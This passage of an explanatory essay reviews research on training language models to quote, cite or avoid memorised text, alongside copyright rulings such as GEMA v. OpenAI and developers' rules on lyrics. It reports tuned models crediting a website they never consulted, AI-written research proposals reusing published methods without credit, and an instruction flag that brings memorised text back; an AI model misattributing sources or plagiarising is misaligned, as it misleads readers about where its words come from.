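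The length rule stops the model from learning to write longer or shorter answers to raise its score. Without it, answers to Natural Questions became about 10% shorter. Zhang and colleagues used the model's own answers as the preferred texts because their copied phrases already fit the question. Training directly on the reference answers from Wikipedia worked poorly. *ParaPO* uses roughly the opposite reward, training models to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages.

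### More copying, with little change in quality

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. The table gives average QUIP-Scores. ELI5 is a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the model did not train on it. "Best of 32" means writing 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 26.8% |
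| Asking it to use Wikipedia | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Best of 32 answers | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% |

Quote-Tuning beat best-of-32 selection while writing only one answer per question. The ELI5 result shows that the tendency to quote carries over to a different style of question. Other models also improved, but by less. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 33.0% to 43.0%, Gemma 2 9B from 30.0% to 44.9% and Starling 7B from 33.8% to 44.4%.

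The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 130%, comes from a different task, in which a version of Llama 2 without chat training continued passages from Wikipedia. Its score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. The results on questions are a better guide to ordinary use, because copying Wikipedia is easier to justify when the task is to continue a Wikipedia article.

Zhang and colleagues report that answer quality stayed the same or improved. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, compares the wording of an answer with a reference answer. It rose from 22.4 to 24.2 on Natural Questions, but the reference answers there come from Wikipedia, so copying Wikipedia would raise the score even if the answers were no better. On ELI5, where the references come from Reddit, it fell from 18.8 to 18.3. The model also did slightly worse on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, losing between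 0.7 and 1.6 points.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, are better evidence of a benefit. The share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, and the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. For example, the original model wrote that the sun looks yellow from space, while the tuned model correctly wrote that it looks white. Part of the gain in truthfulness came from noncommittal answers. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, the tuned model answered that it had no information, which counts as truthful but not informative. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers, so the improvement is more certain than its exact size.

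### What changes in an answer

When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James "with 4 championships", then put Bill Russell behind him with five awards. This answer scored 3.9%. The tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and wrote that he "has won the award a record six times", which closely follows Wikipedia. Its answer scored 60.6%.

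In this example, the familiar wording included the right fact. In another, the original model gave the wrong year for the start of the fourteenth season of *Grey's Anatomy*, while the tuned model gave the exact date. But an answer can still be good if it scores low. When asked for the maximum data rate of the 802.11a wireless standard, the original model correctly answered 54 megabits per second in one short sentence and scored 7.1%. The tuned model gave the same figure in two long sentences and scored 32.3%.

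### Copied words without credit

The tuned model's answer about Abdul-Jabbar has no quotation marks and doesn't mention Wikipedia, so a reader can't tell which words are copied or where to look for them. A student who handed it in as original work could be accused of plagiarism. The answer still scores well because QUIP-Score measures only whether the words match.

Crediting the source can even lower the score. Suppose the model put the 60-character copied run in its 100-character answer in quotation marks and added "According to Wikipedia," and a space at the start. The 26 extra characters would raise the number of strings to 102, but the same 36 would match, so the score would fall from 47% to 35%. When two answers must be about the same length, an acknowledgement takes up room that more copied text could fill.

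A tuned answer can also credit the wrong source. In one answer about the chocolate maker Cadbury, which scored 73.8%, the model wrote that Cadbury sells its products in over 50 countries "according to the company's website", although it had not consulted any website. The reference passage from Wikipedia does put the number above 50. However, the model also gave Cadbury's owner as the Kraft Foods Group, while the passage names Mondelez International, which was originally called Kraft Foods.

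### False sentences from true fragments

In the paper's examples, highlighting marks the parts of an answer that match Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues write that readers need to check the parts without full highlighting, which implies that they can trust the fully highlighted parts. This is unsafe, because matching fragments can combine into a false sentence.

The Wikipedia passage about the basketball award states that Abdul-Jabbar "won the award a record six times" and that Russell and Michael Jordan "won the award five times". Someone could combine these into "Michael Jordan won the award a record six times." That sentence is false, but 15 of its 24 strings occur in the passage, so it scores 62.5%, higher than the 60.6% for the tuned model's correct answer. The two matching fragments overlap at "won the award" and together cover the whole sentence, so the software would highlight every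 word.

Longer strings would reduce such errors but miss more genuine copying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that long quotations are preferable, but that their reward doesn't distinguish a few long ones from many short ones. They suggest that future rewards could also depend on whether a quotation is complete and useful in context.

### Showing the reader the matches

Without software that marks the matches, quoted text looks like ordinary prose to a reader. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could check the tuned answers faster. In the Stanford comparison, the quoted sentences that people checked fastest had quotation marks, and people could compare them with the source passage.

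*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that comes closer to giving readers what they need. It highlights long, distinctive phrases in an answer that also occur in the model's training data, and shows up to ten documents for each phrase. For an answer about Seattle's Space Needle, a user can open a page that contains the same words about the 1962 World's Fair and often follow a link to the original website. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents and takes roughly 4.5 seconds to trace an answer of about 450 tokens.

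The tool needs the model's full training data, which most companies keep private. Liu and colleagues also warn that the documents it finds are not citations or supporting evidence, and the same caution applies to a match in Wikipedia.

### Choosing what the model may copy

The same method could train a model to copy gossip sites or private emails. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use it only with carefully chosen public sources such as Wikipedia, to avoid violating privacy or copyright. They acknowledge that an attacker could use similar training to extract sensitive information from a model, although auditors might use it to find out what a model had trained on. For copyrighted material, they call for "proper attribution".

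Wikipedia is a sensible choice, but its licence lets people reuse the text only if they credit the source, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to do so. Trusted text also goes out of date. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia is from March 2020, so training can favour the wording of an old article over a correct account of later events.

Zhang and colleagues present Quote-Tuning as a complement to citations and leave it to later work to attach a source to each quotation. Software could do this after the model writes its answer, or the model could learn to name the source itself.

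### Naming the source from memory

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to name the document behind each claim without searching for it. An answer might give the date of a basketball game and then the title of the article that reported it.

The simplest version of the training, passive indexing, adds each document's title to the end of its text. Models learned to connect the title with the document's exact words, but they seldom gave the right title when they expressed a fact in other words. Active indexing adds two kinds of practice, both written by other language models:

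- In the first, a question names a document and asks about a person, place or idea in it, and the answer explains what the document states.
- In the second, a question requires facts from two or more documents, and the answer gives a title after each claim.

Afterwards, the model trains on ordinary questions whose answers include citations. When it writes a citation, software restricts it to titles in the collection, much as GopherCite's software allowed only text from its documents. This prevents the model from inventing a title, but it can still choose the wrong one.

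The table shows citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B after each kind of training, and for GPT-4.1, which received only a few examples in its prompt. For the first two collections, an automatic checker decided whether the cited document supported the claim. For the other two, the cited title had to match the title of the document the question was based on.

| Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
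|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Other web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1 because the software couldn't restrict it to the right titles and because a language model had made up many of the web pages' titles. GPT-4.1 gave far more of the expected short answers, with 52.7% on the Wikipedia questions compared with 27.6% for the trained Qwen model.

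The trained models did more than guess a title that sounded relevant. In a test using only the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues ranked all the titles by how closely they resembled each question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th out of 6,822 on average. Even when the correct title ranked low, about 40% of the model's citations were right. Larger models did better, but the best result in the main tests was only 40.9% correct citations, from a 14-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

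Some correct answers came with wrong citations. One model explained well why online communities decline as they grow, but repeatedly cited an article about the far right in Canada. Another gave the correct date for the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season, but cited the general Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which doesn't contain the date.

Searching for documents works better than answering from memory when the search results are good. On the fictional documents, a RAG system with good results answered 62.2% of questions correctly, while the model working from memory answered 31.9%. When the results were mostly poor, the RAG system fell to 19.8%, and a model that combined its memory with the retrieved documents reached 36.1%. Naming sources from memory is therefore most useful as a backup, and it requires a lot of practice text. The main version used 2.75 billion tokens, about seven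 times as many as the original documents contained.

Quote-Tuning trains a model to reproduce a source's wording without naming the source, and Cite Pretrain does the reverse. A better reward would count copied text only when it is in quotation marks and software finds the whole quotation in the document the answer names. Crediting Wikipedia would then raise the score, and the false sentence about Michael Jordan would get no reward as a quotation, because the full sentence isn't in the passage. Checking quotations this way would need an index that records where each passage comes from, which takes much more space than a Bloom filter.

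## Copyrighted books and lyrics

Quote-Tuning rewards exact copying, which can infringe copyright. A chatbot that prints a whole song lyric or a chapter of a recent novel may infringe even if it gets every word right and names the author. Copyright covers the wording of a text, not its facts or ideas, so a model can usually report the content in its own words. When the wording matters, copying it requires the author's permission or a legal exception, the most important of which is for quotation.

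### When the law allows a quotation

The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that covers most of the world, requires its members to permit quotation from works already lawfully available to the public. The quotation must be compatible with fair practice, be no longer than its purpose justifies, and name the source and any author named in it. A 2001 EU directive contains a similar exception and lists criticism and review as examples of a suitable purpose.

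US courts judge quotations by the same fair use test as other copying. They weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. Credit is not one of the four factors, so naming the author doesn't make a copy lawful.

None of these laws sets a word limit for copying. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from the heart of Gerald Ford's memoirs before the book was published. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU Court of Justice held that copyright can cover an 11-word extract if it expresses the author's own creativity.

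### A line, a lyric and an old poem

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a review of "Männer" ("Men"), a song by the German singer Herbert Grönemeyer. The review names Grönemeyer and quotes three words, "Männer weinen heimlich" ("men cry in secret"), to argue that the song is about hidden weakness. This quotation meets the Berne and EU conditions and would very probably be fair use in the United States.

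If the user asks for the whole lyric instead, the quotation doesn't support an argument. It copies the entire text, so the user no longer needs to visit a licensed lyrics site. The chatbot should summarise the song, quote a line or two if the user wants to discuss them, and link to a licensed copy.

A Shakespeare sonnet is out of copyright, so the chatbot should give it in full. A later poem may be out of copyright in one country but not in another. Hermann Hesse's novel *Steppenwolf* (1927) contains a poem called "The Immortals". The German original has been free to copy in the United States since 2023, because copyright in works of that age lasts 95 years after publication. In Germany, copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected there until the end of 2032. A recent translation has its own copyright, as modern Bible translations do.

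### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Männer". On 11 November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court (Landgericht München I) ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It found unlawful copies of the lyrics both in the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o and in ChatGPT's answers (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

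GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics or chorus were. The answers contained recognisable lyrics, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI did not dispute that its training data included all nine texts. The court considered the matches too long and complex to be chance.

OpenAI argued that a model stores no texts, only numbers that reflect patterns across all of its training data, and that nobody could point to the part that holds a particular song. The court held that this makes no difference. An MP3 file discards part of a recording, but it is still a copy because a device can play the music from it. In the court's view, a lyric is likewise present in the model if a simple question can bring it out. The comparison is persuasive for a lyric that comes out nearly whole but weaker for fragments, because experiments by Huang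 and colleagues suggest that a model partly rebuilds a memorised text from its general knowledge of language.

OpenAI also relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. LG München I accepted that the exception covers the copies needed to assemble training data. But it held that the exception doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because they serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't permit training on copyrighted works at all. This could be the most far-reaching part of the judgment, since OpenAI said it could not completely prevent its models from reproducing training data.

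Short extracts were enough to infringe copyright, even when other lines in the answer were invented. In one answer, ChatGPT got the first four lines of "Männer" right, a total of 15 words, but made up other lines. The court found those 15 words original enough for copyright and still recognisable among the invented lines. It reached the same conclusion about the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad".

The two sides also disagreed about who had made the copies. OpenAI blamed the user, who decides what to ask for. To show how a user can provoke an answer, it gave the court a riddle of 13 small questions whose answers, when joined, formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because a user who supplies a lyric piece by piece might be responsible for the result, but GEMA's lawyers had asked only for songs by title.

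The court rejected OpenAI's quotation defence in a few sentences, reasoning that a model cannot pursue the purpose a quotation requires, such as defending an opinion. The result is right, because these answers printed lyrics without discussing them, but the reasoning is too broad. Taken literally, it would also rule out the three-word quotation in the review, even though the person who asked for the review has an obvious reason to quote. It is also odd that the court looked for the purpose in the model, since it treated OpenAI as the one making the copies.

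GEMA lost on one point, its objection to ChatGPT crediting altered lyrics to the real songwriters. The court dismissed that claim partly because its order already barred OpenAI from using the altered lyrics. In two answers, ChatGPT had credited the band that performed the song instead of its lyricists.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics, disclose the revenue it had earned from them and pay damages, with the amount to be set at a later stage. The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a law firm's summary, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. OpenAI had estimated that an appeal hearing was about 18 months away, which would put it in mid-2027. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, an early blog post on the ruling, calls parts of the court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

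On 31 July 2026, the same court barred the AI music company Suno from copying five works and the chorus of a sixth to train its music generator (LG München I, 2026). The court again treated memorisation as copying, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), which notes that this contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Courts in different countries may therefore disagree about whether a model contains a copy, even when they agree that a printed lyric is a copy.

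### Cases in the United States

The two best-known American rulings on AI and books, both from June 2025, mainly concern training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but wrote that the case would have been different if the authors had also complained about copies in the model's answers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors could not get Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.

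Verbatim output is central to the lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper got ChatGPT to produce entire articles, according to heise's *Autocomplete*. OpenAI replied that the prompts were misleading, that no real user would write them, and that verbatim reproduction is a "rare bug". In April 2025, the judge let the main copyright claims proceed. The case was still unresolved when heise reported on it after the Munich judgment.

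Music publishers have sued Anthropic over lyrics. In January 2025, the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics. Two months later, the judge refused the publishers' request for an early order to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics. Neither decision settled whether reproducing a lyric in a chatbot's output infringes copyright.

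Programmers had less success with their lawsuit over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that they said reproduced their code without credit. In 2024, the judge dismissed their claim about missing copyright notices because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies, and the programmers appealed. An American court may therefore require an exact match for a claim about missing credit, while the Munich court found that recognisable lines were enough for infringement.

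### Measuring near-verbatim memorisation

Researchers measuring how much a model has memorised must decide whether to count near copies as well as exact ones. Usually they give the model the start of a passage, have it write the most likely continuation and check for an exact match, so a continuation with one changed comma doesn't count as memorised. Cooper and colleagues instead estimate how likely an open model is to write the original or something very close to it.

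They count how many tokens someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn a continuation into the original, and set a limit of, for example, five. The near-verbatim risk is the total probability of all continuations within that limit:

$$p_{\varepsilon}=\sum_{v:\,d(v,z)\le\varepsilon}P(v\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the start of the passage, $z$ is the original continuation, $v$ is a possible continuation, $d$ is the number of changes and $\varepsilon$ is the most changes allowed. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, only an exact copy counts.

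Nobody can add up all of these probabilities directly, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with one or two tokens replaced. Researchers could instead sample from the model many times and count the near-copies, but that is slow. If 1% of the answers are near-copies, researchers need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate a risk of 1 in 1,000 reliably, they need about 100,000 samples.

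Cooper and colleagues propose a method that builds several continuations side by side and keeps only the most probable ones at each step, usually 20. Memorised text is unusually probable, so the search tends to keep near-copies. Adding up their probabilities gives a minimum for the risk that the model will produce a near-copy, because the search can miss some. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the method found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

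Exact matching misses many passages that a model can copy almost word for word. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages met this threshold when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% when near-copies were included. For some passages in the study, including near-copies raised the chance of extraction from zero to over 85%, possibly because the test lets the model choose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. A single unusual word or punctuation mark in the original can then make an exact copy impossible.

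Counting near-copies is also closer to the Munich court's approach, but it cannot replace a legal judgment. Changing five tokens in a 50-token passage would usually leave it recognisable, but could also remove its most original phrase. The tests also give the model the true opening of each passage, which ordinary users seldom do. Even so, heise reports that researchers have obtained long, nearly verbatim passages of copyrighted books from deployed commercial models.

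### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority. The first version, from 2024, included a rule that the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that the rule's two examples were requests for song lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the revised version gives the rule the highest priority, so neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it. The rule sets no word limit, so the model must judge how much it can quote.

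Anthropic sets out Claude's values in a document it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights, but treats brief quotation, analysis and parody as usually legitimate. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the document in January 2026 under terms that let anyone copy it freely.

Anthropic's system prompts, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, are stricter. The company publishes the prompts for its consumer apps, and Willison (2026) discusses one of the newer versions in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. That prompt bars Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics, poems or book passages, even when users paste in the text line by line or claim to have written it, according to 0dev's summary of Willison's post, *Anthropic Updates Claude System Prompts to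 Strictly Block Copyrighted Lyrics and Text*. Works first published before 1929 are exempt, and Claude has to rely on its own knowledge of publication dates.

That cutoff matched US law in 2024, but works from 1929 and 1930 have since become free to copy there. The cutoff is too generous for Germany, where it would let Claude print "The Immortals" six years early. The rule on pasted text makes it harder to get around the ban, but it could also stop a songwriter from getting help with the second verse of her own song.

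Some of Claude's instructions have also limited quotations from search results to fewer than 20 words. The limit appears in leaked instructions for Claude's tools, which Anthropic had not published and which Willison (2025) discusses in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*.

### What a word limit costs

A fixed limit on how many words a model may quote is easy for the model to follow and for software to check, and it stops a chatbot from reprinting a news article whose publisher depends on people visiting its site. But a 20-word limit would still allow a chatbot to reproduce an entire short poem, or the 15 words of the song "Männer" that a Munich court found to infringe copyright.

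The same limit can cut off a quotation where the exact words matter most. Suppose a medicine leaflet reads "Take one or two tablets every four to six hours as needed. Do not take more than eight tablets in any 24 hours." A quotation of the first 19 words would end at "eight tablets" and omit the period the maximum applies to. A paraphrase would avoid the limit but be harder to check.

When the source is a statute, the limit often protects no one's copyright. Germany's copyright act excludes statutes and court decisions from copyright, and US federal statutes are also free to copy. The German definition of text and data mining, which was central to OpenAI's defence, is 27 words long, and a lawyer who wants to know whether it covers a memorised lyric needs the full wording.

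A better rule would depend on the source and the purpose. Models could quote statutes, old poems and licensed texts at any length, preferably with software inserting the exact text. They could quote as much of other works as the discussion needs, with credit. They would need to be especially careful with lyrics and short poems, because a few words may be a large part of the work. This rule requires more judgement than counting words, so a word limit is still a reasonable fallback when a model can't tell what kind of text it is quoting.

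A complete ban on quoting lyrics would stop models from helping people who can't make out the words of a song. A reader of thezvi's newsletter who can make out only about 90% of sung words objected to such refusals, giving "sweet dreams are made of *what*" as an example. Supplying the missing word, "this", would hardly harm the songwriters.

Rights holders worry more that chatbots will replace the places where people now find their work. GEMA told the Munich court that users no longer need to visit the original website, and it wants licence fees for both training and outputs (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI replied that the lyrics were already free online, that it takes many measures to prevent copying, and that GEMA was using the case to force a licensing scheme on it. OpenAI also warned that it might have to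 withdraw its service from Germany.

LG München I answered that other websites' copying is no excuse and that OpenAI could buy a licence. Training can make a model less likely to recite what it has memorised, but a user who wants the lyric still wouldn't get it. With a licence, a chatbot could fetch the correct text from a database, as Fanar-Sadiq does with Quran verses, and the songwriters would be paid.

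## ParaPO, trained against copying while keeping quotation

CopyPasteLLM and Quote-Tuning reward a model for copying. *ParaPO*, published by Chen, Brahman and colleagues in April 2025, does the reverse and trains a model to prefer a paraphrase over a passage it has memorised. The aim is to reduce regurgitation, the unintended output of memorised text, as when someone asks for a new story and gets part of an old one. This is difficult because the model relies on the same memory when a user asks for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

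### Finding and rewording memorised passages

ParaPO is short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization. It builds its training pairs like this:

1. The model reads the first 64 tokens of each of a million random web pages from the Pile and writes the next 32.
2. Software measures how closely each continuation matches the real one, using the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order.
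3. The researchers keep the 16,000 closest matches, each a passage of 96 tokens.
4. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rewrites each passage in different words, with the same meaning and about the same length.
5. The original model trains on the pairs with DPO. The paraphrase is the preferred text and the memorised passage is the rejected one.

The researchers searched separately for each model they trained. The 16,000 passages are just the best 1.6% of matches, so some may be predictable rather than memorised.

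One of the passages is a hospital's job advertisement, in which staff come to work with "the simple aim of changing the world". In the paraphrase, they have "a shared goal of making a profound impact". The paraphrase is vaguer and a little weaker, but DPO trains the model to prefer it. The pairs also contain no questions, so the model can't learn from them that a request for a famous poem is different from a request for a new one.

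### Less copying and almost no quotation

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For web pages and books, the model continued a passage from its opening, and the score is the percentage of continuations that closely matched the original. For creative writing, the score is the percentage of 11-word sequences in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. The last column gives the percentage of requested quotations that the model recalled.

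| Training | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning a set of books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen texts, worked perfectly on the books it targeted but barely reduced copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying in every test, although its training data did not include the test passages. It was important to train on passages the model had memorised, since training on random ones barely affected the copying of books.

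But the model also nearly stopped quoting on request. The quotation test used prompts such as "Provide the first 100 words" of a title, for well-known books and poems that are out of copyright. An answer passed if it matched a little over half of the first 50 words in the right order. Even by this lenient standard, the model's success rate fell from about one in four to one in 67.

Other scores fell less, by 2.8 points on a test of general knowledge and 4.5 on school mathematics. The losses were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose recall of quotations fell from 31.0% to 12.5% and whose mathematics score rose slightly.

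ParaPO mainly breaks up long runs of copied text. The share of five-word sequences in the Llama model's stories that also appear in the Pile fell only from 99.0% to 98.4% after ParaPO training. This is unsurprising, because most five-word phrases are ordinary English. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to stop reproducing a memorised text once it has written a long stretch of it. If they are right, the method does little to stop the model from copying a short, distinctive line from a poem.

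### An instruction that permits or forbids copying

To restore the model's ability to quote, the researchers added an instruction to the start of each training pair, either "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", chosen at random. The model learns to prefer the paraphrase, as before, when the instruction is "No", and the memorised passage when it is "Yes". In the best version, these pairs made up half of the training data. The other half was general preference data, which teaches a model to give helpful answers.

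They tested this on Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to follow instructions. The last two columns show results on two tests of instruction following. IFEval checks whether answers meet requirements such as a word limit, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with another system's.

| Tulu 3 8B | Web pages | Creative writing | Quotations | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
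|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO without the instruction | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| Copying allowed | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |
| Copying forbidden | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |

The model recalled almost as many quotations as before when copying was allowed. With copying forbidden, it reproduced far fewer web pages but followed instructions noticeably worse. This loss was larger without the general preference data, when forbidding copying cut web regurgitation to 0.1% but also lowered the AlpacaEval score to 5.2. Telling the original model to write nothing that exists on the internet reduced copying much less. Web regurgitation fell to 16.0%, creative overlap to 8.4%, and quotation recall to 17.3%.

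Tulu's ordinary instruction training had already reduced creative overlap from 17.3% to 8.7% and book regurgitation from 16.0% to 1.2%, while quotation recall rose slightly. A developer starting from a finished chatbot therefore has less copying left to remove than the results for the raw model suggest.

The model's recovered ability to quote also shows that ParaPO doesn't erase the memorised text. ParaPO changes when the model uses that text, so anyone who can set the instruction to "Yes" can get much of it back. This makes the method a poor way to meet the Munich court's objection to lyrics inside the model as well as in its output.

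A single instruction is also too coarse for many tasks. Someone who asks for a wedding speech may want one exact line from a Shakespeare sonnet and original wording everywhere else. "Copying: Yes" permits the line but leaves the rest of the speech as likely to contain borrowed text as before. The model doesn't learn from either setting to use quotation marks or name Shakespeare. Chen and colleagues tested only two fixed instructions, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and left more varied instructions to later work.

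### Plagiarism in other words

Reducing a text's overlap with its source doesn't necessarily make it more honest, because plagiarism means using someone else's words or ideas without credit. A student who replaces every word of a classmate's essay with a synonym has still plagiarised it, and may have hidden this better than a student who copied it exactly. When Chen and colleagues checked Tulu's stories for plot events and characters borrowed from existing books, ParaPO made little difference. The share of stories with many borrowed events fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, and the share with several borrowed characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%.

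*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) separates three kinds of plagiarism. Verbatim plagiarism copies the exact words, paraphrase plagiarism replaces or reorders them, and idea plagiarism reuses the main content in a shorter or longer form. The researchers compared the output of GPT-2 (2019) with a recreation of its training data. They did not count sentences in proper quotation marks as plagiarism.

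Their results show how one kind can fall while the others rise. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on three specialised collections, then counted how many of 10,000 new documents plagiarised the original training data. With one common sampling method, the counts were:

| Model | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 65 | 32 | 38 |
| Fine-tuned on patents | 0 | 171 | 161 |
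| Fine-tuned on COVID-19 papers | 0 | 79 | 122 |
| Fine-tuned on research abstracts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A test for exact copying alone would have found none in the three fine-tuned models. The figures in the other two columns are less certain. In one labelled test, the detector found only 30% of idea plagiarism, so it probably missed many cases. It may also have flagged some text that wasn't plagiarized. One of the examples is a sentence saying that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of severe COVID-19, which many people have written independently.

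Developers can also counter all three kinds of plagiarism while a model is writing. *FOCUS* (2024) describes a method that prompts a model to plagiarise in each of the three ways, then penalises the tokens those prompts favour. This reduced measured plagiarism in academic writing and short stories. But steering a model away from its sources doesn't make it credit the ones it still uses.

Idea plagiarism is hardest to catch in research, where the idea matters most. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step for step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works. The researchers then emailed the people who wrote those works to ask whether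 they agreed.

A score of 4 or 5 counted as plagiarism. The original authors confirmed it for 24% of the documents, and the figure rises to 36% if cases where nobody could be reached are included. One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", used the same method as a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers judging novelty in an earlier study had not noticed the match.

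The experts were told to presume plagiarism, so they may have looked too hard for it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. The experts also saw no proposals written by people, so the study gives no human rate for comparison. Comparing documents also can't rule out that two researchers arrived at the same method independently. Still, the resonance graph is hard to excuse, because a researcher who published it would be taking credit for someone else's method.

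Software did badly at finding such sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals and ran 36 of the results through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system. Neither identified any of the sources. GPT-4o recognised 89.0% of a larger set when it was given the original paper with the proposal, but only 68.5% when it had to search for the paper. Once a model has reworded an idea without credit, the hard part is finding the source, which a citation would have identified.

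### Three rewards for the same four answers

Suppose a driver asks how heavy a lorry can cross a certain bridge. An inspection report from 2024 states, "The bridge can safely carry one lorry of up to 18 tonnes at a time." A model could use this invented sentence in four ways:

- **Credited quotation:** According to the 2024 inspection report, "the bridge can safely carry one lorry of up to 18 tonnes at a time".
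- **Uncredited copy:** The bridge can safely carry one lorry of up to 18 tonnes at a time.
- **Credited paraphrase:** According to the 2024 inspection report, lorries weighing 18 tonnes or less can cross safely, but only one at a time.
- **Uncredited paraphrase:** Lorries weighing 18 tonnes or less can cross safely, but only one at a time.

One possible reward is overlap, here the share of an answer's words that belong to runs of at least four words from the report. It is a simple relative of QUIP-Score, the reward in Quote-Tuning. A reward against overlap is 1 minus that share, which is close in spirit to ParaPO. A third reward gives 1 point to an answer that passes all four of these tests and 0 to any other:

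1. **Exactness:** everything inside quotation marks matches the named source word for word.
2. **Credit:** every claim that needs a source names one.
3. **Support:** the source exists and supports the claim.
4. **Need:** each quotation and citation helps to answer the question, and the answer quotes if the user asked for the exact words.

| Answer | For overlap | Against overlap | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
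| Credited quotation | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Uncredited copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Credited paraphrase | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Uncredited paraphrase | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The reward for overlap ranks the uncredited copy first because, like QUIP-Score, it lowers an answer's score for the words that name the source. The reward against overlap gives both paraphrases full marks, credited or not, and lowers the score of the credited quotation. Only the four tests separate the credited answers from the uncredited ones. The credited quotation and the credited paraphrase score equally on these tests, which is right for a driver who only wants the weight limit. If a lawyer asked for the report's exact words, the paraphrase would fail the test of need.

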